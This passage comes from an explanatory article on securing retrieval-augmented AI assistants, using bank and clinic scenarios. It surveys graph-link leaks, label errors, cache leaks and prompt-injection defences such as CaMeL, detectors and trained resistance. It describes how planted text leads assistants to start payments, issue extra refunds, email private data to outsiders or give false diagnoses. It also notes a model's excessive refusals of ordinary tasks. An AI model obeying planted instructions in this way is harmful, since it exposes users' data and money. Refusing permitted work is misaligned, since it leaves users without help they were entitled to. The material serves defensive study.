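Arceo and Narsing exclude from their threat model attackers who control the server, insiders with infrastructure access, and information leaked through response times or caches. Row-level security does not protect against someone who can rewrite its policies.

### Links from permitted to forbidden records

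Some assistants supplement similarity search with a knowledge graph, a map of the people, companies and things that documents mention. After the search finds a passage, the system follows its links to gather related material. Suppose a letter in Ana's file names a solicitor who also acts for Ben:

1. The search checks permissions and finds Ana's letter.
2. The system follows a link from the letter to the solicitor.
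3. It follows another link from the solicitor to a letter in Ben's file.
4. It adds Ben's letter to the context.

The first step enforces the rule correctly, but the third step runs with the graph program's own permissions, which cover every file. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) compares this program to a confused deputy. No one has to plant any text, because customers naturally share solicitors, landlords and employers.

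Thornton tested it in laboratory experiments on three collections and counted the questions that brought at least one forbidden item into the context. He devised the permissions himself, for example by treating each department in the Enron emails as a separate group with its own files.

| Collection | Size | Questions that leaked | After a permission check at every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 1,000 documents | 95% | 0% |
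| Enron emails | 50,000 emails | 70% | 0% |
| US company filings | 887 sections | 9% | 0% |

With the graph switched off, the same filtered search leaked nothing. With it on, 334 of 350 ordinary questions in the invented company caused leaks, and on average 16 of the 110 items in the context were forbidden. Shared employees were the most common identifiable link. In a hospital, one doctor's name could connect thousands of charts in the same way.

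These rates describe what reached the model, not what users saw. When Thornton gave leaked context to several models, about 3% to 32% of the leaked names appeared in the answers, depending on the model and the collection.

Checking permission again at every link added less than a millisecond but removed useful material. The solicitor in the example belongs to no single customer, so a check that requires an owner discards him along with Ben's letter. In the invented company, the number of permitted items in the context fell from 94 to 56. Thornton proposes, but did not test, recording every group whose documents mention a person or thing. The system could then follow links through the solicitor for Ana, provided it checked permission for each letter it reached.

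### Wrong, missing and outdated labels

A filter relies on the labels on the records. If a clerk scans Ben's letter into Ana's file, the letter gets Ana's customer number, and every check will allow her to read it. Row-level security has the same weakness, because its policy compares the login with a number stored in the row.

Thornton reports that leakage stayed at zero when he randomly changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", and when an attacker forged the ownership labels on up to 10% of planted items. Liu and colleagues incorrectly cite his study as showing that defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are wrong.

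Neither test shows that wrong labels are harmless. The random changes left the ownership labels intact, and those did most of the filtering. But a restricted document wrongly marked as public in the user's own department should still have got through, so a leakage rate of exactly zero may mean that the scoring treated the altered labels as correct. In the forgery test, the attacker relabeled only his own text, which does not expose anyone else's records. Thornton warns that targeted forgery could defeat the check if people can choose the labels on documents they upload.

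An experiment by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence. They removed 12.5% of the labels and had the filter admit any document without one. The model again copied protected text verbatim in 9.4% to 12.5% of the tests, close to the share of missing labels. A filter that rejects unlabelled documents would prevent those leaks, but it would also hide the documents from people entitled to see them. On a hospital ward, the hidden document might be a list of allergies. A hospital that uses this stricter filter therefore needs staff who can correct labels quickly.

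Where no reliable label exists, software may have to judge sensitivity from the wording. Liu and colleagues report that one such filter's recall fell to 74.35% when questions omitted project names. In the original study, *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the filter decides whether a car company's system may send an engineer's question to an outside model. It does not control who can read which records.

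The 74.35% also combines questions that name a project with questions that don't. The filter caught 100 of the 101 sensitive questions that named a project, but only about 42 of the other 90, or 47%, judging from the published totals. The task was also hard for a human expert, who caught 76.44% of the mixed set. A bank would face the same difficulty if it used such a filter to keep customer information from an outside model. The filter would have an obvious clue in "Why did we refuse Ben's mortgage?" but not in "Why did we refuse the one with the gambling debts?"

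Labels can become outdated. If the permissions and the searchable passages are in separate systems, a change in one takes time to reach the other. In Budigi and Sirigiri's test, this delay averaged 3.54 milliseconds, and keeping both in one database eliminated it. If a hospital copies its staffing records to the search system once a night, the delay could be as long as 24 hours, and a nurse who changed wards in the morning could still search her old patients' charts until that night's copy.

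Permission can also expire during a conversation. Suppose a nurse opens Carl's chart through the assistant at 6:50 and her shift ends at 7:00. At 7:10 the chart is still in the context, so she can ask about it without starting a new search. Arceo and Narsing identify this build-up of earlier material as a separate route for leaks and propose authorising each turn. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) extends the requirement to longer tasks, in which an agent may hand work to another agent or retry a failed step after someone has withdrawn the permission. In the nurse's case, the system would have to remove Carl's chart and any earlier answers based on it from the context.

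### Caches, shared answers and inference

Applications often cache answers to avoid paying to generate them again. Bodea and colleagues list cached answers, conversation histories and logs among places where private information can leak. A cache that looks up answers by the meaning of the question is especially dangerous in a bank. When Ana and Ben both type "show my recent transactions", their questions have identical vectors. If Ana asks first, the cache could give Ben her answer without running a search or checking the database policy.

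The bank can store each customer's saved answers separately. Separating them by user may not be enough for staff, because a nurse's permissions change between shifts. The application should also check that she is still allowed to read every record used to produce a saved answer.

Several people may also read one answer. If Dr Mehta asks the assistant a question in a group chat, the system may fetch records with her permissions and show the result to a physiotherapist and a receptionist. With E(u) again standing for the people whose records user u may access, the answer should draw only on:

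⋂ E(u), for all u in the audience

The set of patients whose records everyone in the chat may read shrinks as people join, and adding a receptionist with no access to charts leaves it empty. The assistant could then reply to Dr Mehta privately. It is harder to protect the records from someone who joins later, because the answer is already in the chat.

Records that a person is allowed to read can also reveal what is in a record she isn't allowed to read. Suppose the receptionist can see that Carl has an appointment in room 4 on Thursday afternoon, and another page lists room 4 on Thursdays as the HIV clinic. She needs the appointment book to do her job, and the page is open to all staff. If she asks the assistant why Carl is coming in, it can combine the appointment with the room listing and suggest a diagnosis without opening his chart. She could have worked this out herself, but the assistant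 can do it for every patient in the appointment book in a few minutes.

A permission check on each record cannot catch a user who pieces together unknown content over many questions, because every record passes. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that defending against this requires looking at the questions as a whole. In that survey, 31 of 64 papers on attacks dealt with broad aims such as this one or influencing many future answers, but only 2 of 56 papers on defences did. Liu and colleagues found that only 16 of their 118 studies considered an authorised user as the attacker.

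The hospital can prevent the inference about Carl by showing the receptionist a room number without linking it to a clinic. She would then have to ask a nurse when a patient at the desk asks which clinic he is attending.

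## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Even if Ana's bank enforces every permission correctly, a stranger can send her assistant instructions in a payment reference that she is entitled to read. If the assistant follows them, it could start a payment Ana never asked for, leak her data through a link, or tell her something false.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an assistant has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action or harmful output, such as a link that carries private data. They doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for narrower assistants, each of which gives up some flexibility.

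### Leaving text out of the context

A model cannot follow instructions that are left out of its input. If Ana asks how much she spent on trains, the assistant needs dates, amounts and merchant categories, but not the references on incoming payments. Without those references, it cannot tell her what Maria's €40 was for, but the app can still display Maria's reference beside the answer as plain text, without passing it to the model.

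Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to assistants that query databases. Normally the model reads the rows a query returns and decides whether it needs another query. In the safer design, the model writes both the query and a program to process the results before the database returns anything. The program then calculates the answer without any model reading the rows. Text planted in a row therefore can't mislead the assistant, but the assistant also can't notice incomplete results and try again. The user's question can still contain an injection, so the database needs row-level security as well.

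Context minimisation removes text once the model has used it. In a customer-service example, the model turns a customer's message into a database request, and software then deletes the message. The model writes its reply from only the request and the result, so an instruction hidden in the message, such as one to offer a large discount, cannot affect the reply's wording. The reply also cannot address anything the customer wrote that the request left out. A stricter version compares each message with a list of approved requests and refuses any that match none, including legitimate questions the developers did not foresee.

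A chatbot that answers questions from medication leaflets can display only the relevant passages, so that every word comes from the leaflet. A manipulative question could still make the model leave out a warning about who should not take the drug.

Developers can also restrict text before they store it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* recommends limits on length and format, and checks for unusual entries. A date field has no room for instructions, but a payment reference can hold some, and Positive Security got around the 140-character limit by splitting its code between two references. Research on defences has paid this stage little attention. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 papers on attacks dealt mainly with content planted before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 papers on defences dealt mainly with the stored data.

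### Planning before reading

When a task requires the assistant to read text written by outsiders, it can still choose its actions before reading that text. If Ana asks it to email this month's transactions to her accountant, it plans to fetch the transactions and send them to the accountant's saved address, and software blocks any other action. Text planted in a transaction's payment reference cannot add a payment to the plan, but it can change what the email says.

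Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" design splits the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, such as functions that send email. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a placeholder, and ordinary software inserts the real text when it carries out the privileged model's instructions.

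CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this into a working system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request before it sees any retrieved text.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step involves reading untrusted text.
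3. The interpreter records which sources each value came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values against security rules.

Tracking matters because planted text can alter the values in a plan without changing its steps. Let readers(x) be the set of people who may see source x. If the program computes a value v from sources x₁ to xₙ, a simple rule for sending it to recipient r is:

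readers(v) = ⋂ readers(xᵢ)

allow send(v, r) if and only if r ∈ readers(v)

If a stranger's reference makes the quarantined model put Ana's balance into a message to the stranger, the interpreter blocks the message, however the reference is worded. A second rule can require that the account number and amount of every payment come only from trusted sources.

The second rule would also stop the assistant from paying an invoice at Ana's request, because a supplier wrote the account number. The rule applies equally to genuine suppliers and fraudsters. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports the same difficulty with tasks that involve reading an untrusted file and acting on it. The assistant cannot complete these tasks unless someone or something endorses the data. Ana could do this by confirming the account number.

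### What CaMeL costs

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo in its original evaluation, while an undefended assistant solved 84%. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary assistant tasks, including some in banking, into which testers insert attacks. Later laboratory experiments found much larger drops in the share of tasks solved. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer system, also called SecureClaw, and *The LLMbda Calculus* compares it with another, Randori.

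| Experiment | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 77% | 84% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 (61%) with SecureClaw |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, security rules on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | Roughly double with Randori |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, security rules off | 21.6 points fewer than with no defence, averaged over five models | 13.4 points fewer for the two strongest models |

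The experiments used different models, tasks and settings, so the table does not show a decline over time. The first three used AgentDojo tasks, and the last used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. SecureClaw's developers also had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may have put it at a disadvantage. None of their 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while some succeeded against SecureClaw. SecureClaw completed twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL because it lets the assistant choose its next step after reading each result.

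The smaller loss for the strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, suggests that better planning will reduce the loss, but planning cannot eliminate it on tasks where the right action depends on untrusted data. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with many such tasks, found that GPT-4o completed far fewer of them with each defence tested than with none.

Tracking can also greatly increase the number of tokens an assistant uses. Fides, described in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces the labels as the assistant works. In a laboratory experiment on assistants that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that an assistant with CaMeL-style planning used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. With Fides, it used 29.6 times as many, because Fides sent the full history back to the planning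 model at every step.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one assistant passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three assistants, all running CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, the second summarised the results and the third sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database reached the third assistant as part of its request. The assistant treated the request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

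The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. In 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each assistant and zero with multi-CaMeL. A bank that uses different assistants for account queries and customer messages would also need to send instructions and data separately.

### Restricting tools, links and recipients

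An assistant that only summarises transactions does not need a payment function. In a laboratory experiment on banking and workplace-chat tasks, *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) compared an assistant that could use every function with one that had a restricted set. The restriction reduced successful attacks from 358 of 747 (48%) to 52 (7%). The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and easy to mislead, so the experiment mainly shows how much a restriction outside the model can achieve.

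An app can block images from outside websites and create links only from a fixed list. *ChainCaps* (2026) attaches this kind of limit to the data. Each value has a label that records where it may still go, such as one screen, one folder or web addresses with a particular beginning. A label on Ana's balance could allow it to appear only in her app, but she would then need another way to send it to her accountant.

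An assistant restricted to approved destinations can still leak data through them, as Singh and Srinivasa showed in a laboratory experiment with a coding assistant. The assistant had to send a status report to an approved service, and planted text told it to send a secret there too. Cutting off network access prevented the leaks, but the assistant then completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. Allowing access to the approved service restored the uploads but also let the secrets through.

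Checking the content helped only partly. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file missed two attacks that sent only the secret value. In a small follow-up, requiring the report to match agreed content exactly stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless formatting changes. A version that ignored formatting handled all four runs correctly. A clinic faces the same problem when its assistant may message Carl through the patient portal but must not send him another patient's test results.

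### Asking the user to confirm

An assistant can ask Ana before it makes a payment or sends a message. Confirmation works best when she expects the action and can check the details on a screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person can miss data hidden in invisible characters. They also consider it impractical to ask for approval each time a database assistant passes data between components.

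The confirmation screen should show the account number and amount from the actual payment request. If the model writes the description, the text that misdirected the payment can also make it look legitimate.

Dr Mehta confirms a summary when she signs it. She may spot an absurd statement, but to notice that an allergy is missing, she has to read Carl's original form, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

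### Detectors and trained resistance

Detectors and training try to make the model harder to mislead without changing what the assistant can do. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a detector called nokast-secureRAG that reads the user's question together with the retrieved text. The context helps because an instruction to delete something is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news article.

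In a laboratory experiment with 659 machine-generated examples, it caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. False alarms would still be a problem in a clinic where attacks are rare. If one intake form in 10,000 contains an attack:

expected false alarms = 9,999 × 0.026 ≈ 260

Staff would have to check about 260 harmless forms to find one attack, or the assistant would have to leave those patients' forms out of its summaries. The real number could be higher or lower, because Rai did not test medical or financial documents, which contain many legitimate instructions. He also did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. The detector caught two of a separate set of 300 passages containing false facts but no instructions, so it would probably miss a patient's false statement that a doctor had tripled his dose.

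Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained the model itself to resist planted instructions. For each training example, an automated attacker made 240 attempts to find wording that misled a small model. The researchers then trained models to answer as if the planted text were absent. The ideal result is:

P(answer | request and data with planted text) = P₀(answer | request and clean data)

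Here P₀ is the original model's distribution of answers. The researchers compared SecPO with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trains on fixed attack templates. They applied both to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model.

| Model | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts | DTaP, fixed attacks | Ordinary AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added training | 26.9% | 81.3% | 50.8% | 71.7% |
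| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% | 45.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% | 7.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 0.0% | – | 2.2% | 70.0% |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. DTaP contains stronger attacks, and the models were tested on it with different agent software, so small differences between their scores mean little. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Chen and colleagues note that recent posts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report substantial progress, but they do not consider the problem solved. They attribute much of Claude Opus 5.0's lower score on ordinary tasks to excessive refusals.

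Meta-SecAlign's rise from 2.2% to 78.8% shows why a low rate on a fixed test can mislead. Let S be 1 if a wording works on a test case and 0 if it does not:

fixed rate = average over cases of S(case, standard wording)

adaptive rate = average over cases of the maximum of S(case, wording) over all wordings tried

A fixed test uses wording that the model's developers may have trained it to resist, but an attacker needs only one wording that works. Successful attacks on the SecPO model cost $34.90 on average, which makes casual attacks less attractive but would not deter someone who expects to steal more.

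In the adaptive test, the attacking program had the advantage of seeing the model's replies. A stranger who sends Ana a payment cannot see what her assistant tells her, but he could open his own account at the bank and practise there, where 800 two-cent payments would total only €16. The test covered only 80 combinations of task and attack, none in banking. Chen and colleagues cite a separate study in which different attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 on banking tasks.

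DTaP includes cases similar to those in banks and clinics. In one, the user asked an assistant to review a customer's support request, and planted text contained an instruction to email the customer's details to an attacker. In another, the user asked for one refund, and the planted text contained instructions to issue many. The Meta-SecAlign model sent the details and refunded ten orders belonging to other customers, while the SecPO model did only what the user had asked. When planted text contained an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the SecPO model still gave the correct one and the Meta-SecAlign model did not.

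The researchers chose these examples to illustrate SecPO's strengths. In the diagnosis case, the attacker's text was in a software tool's description, where a patient like Carl could not put it. Successful attacks on the SecPO model often presented the unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful DTaP attacks, the model also completed the real task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

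### Layered filters or a strict rule

Chen and colleagues argue that a model alone can now be very robust, but that real systems should combine trained models, detectors and isolation because each can fail. They note that even sandboxes, which isolate software from the rest of a system, have failed. Supporters of layered filters can also argue that stricter designs make assistants less useful. Banks already accept some fraud in ordinary payments and manage it with limits, monitoring and refunds, so they could treat a small risk of injection the same way.

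The opposing position is that an assistant should never combine the three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": untrusted text, private data and an outbound channel. On this view, if a detector misses 5% of attacks and a model follows 10%, the combined risk is higher than 0.5%. Multiplying the two rates would be right if the detector and the model failed independently on randomly chosen attacks. But attackers look for text that gets past both, and both have trouble recognising an attack that resembles an ordinary business request.

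The disagreement depends partly on how much harm a successful attack would do. A bank can refund a stolen €50, but a clinic cannot make a disclosed HIV diagnosis private again. The strict rule also limits a narrow assistant much less than one that answers email, whose whole job is to read strangers' messages and reply to them. Even the strict rule does not prevent false answers. If a model has to read untrusted text and write freely about it, only measures that sometimes fail, such as training, detection and human review, can make a false answer less likely.

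### A bank assistant that summarises transactions

Ana's bank can follow the strict rule without losing much. When she asks about her spending, the model fills in one of the bank's query templates, the database applies row-level security, and ordinary software calculates the totals. The model then writes a sentence with placeholders for amounts and names, and the app fills in the placeholders. Payers' names need the same treatment as references, because outsiders can influence them too.

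| Possible failure | Measure that stops it | Function lost |
|---|---|---|
| A reference makes the model display a false security warning | The model reads no references or names | Answers about what a payment was for |
| Planted text sends Ana's data to a stranger | The assistant cannot send email, and its replies contain no links or outside images | Sending a summary to an accountant |
| Planted text starts a payment | The assistant has no payment function | Paying an invoice through the chat |
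| The model states the wrong total | Software inserts the figures | Freer commentary on her spending |

The app can display references in a separate list labelled as messages from payers. A stranger could still write a phone number there, but it would no longer appear as advice from the bank.

If customers want their payments sorted by purpose, a quarantined model can read one reference at a time and return a category such as rent, gift or bill. A planted instruction could then make the stranger's own payment appear as rent, but could not affect any other payment. The bank would pay for one model call per reference, and the assistant could not connect two references that only make sense together.

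### A clinic assistant that summarises intake notes

The model has to read Carl's form because Dr Mehta wants it summarised, but the clinic can withhold everything else during that step. It can give the form to a quarantined model that has no tools and no access to other charts. An instruction in the form then cannot make the model look up another patient or send a message. However, the assistant also cannot compare Carl's symptoms with his earlier notes in the same step.

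For a diagnosis chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest turning the patient's description into a structured record with no free text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a similar restriction, in which a quarantined model may answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. Carl's record could contain symptoms from a medical list, their duration in days and whether he reports an allergy. A second program could safely combine this record with his chart, because the record cannot contain instructions.

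The record can still be false, because planted text could make the model choose "no allergy" when Carl has written that penicillin makes his throat swell. The clinic can reduce this risk by asking about allergies with a tick-box that software copies without a model. The free text would then matter less for that question, but Carl might still tick the wrong box and explain the mistake in the free text.

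A fixed list also loses detail that a doctor may need. If Carl writes that his chest feels tight only when he carries shopping upstairs, the record may reduce this to "chest pain, 14 days". Dr Mehta would not see that exertion brings it on, which could point to heart disease. The app should display Carl's original words beside the record.

If Dr Mehta prefers a written summary, the quarantined model can write one for her screen, labelled as the patient's account. Carl's planted text could distort it, and training or a detector would make that less likely but not rule it out. The clinic should not save the summary as a clinician's note, because another assistant could later retrieve it as trusted text. Doctronic's chatbot carried a false opioid dose into later conversations in a similar way. Dr Mehta would have to write her own note from the summary and the original form, so the assistant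 would reduce her reading but not her typing.
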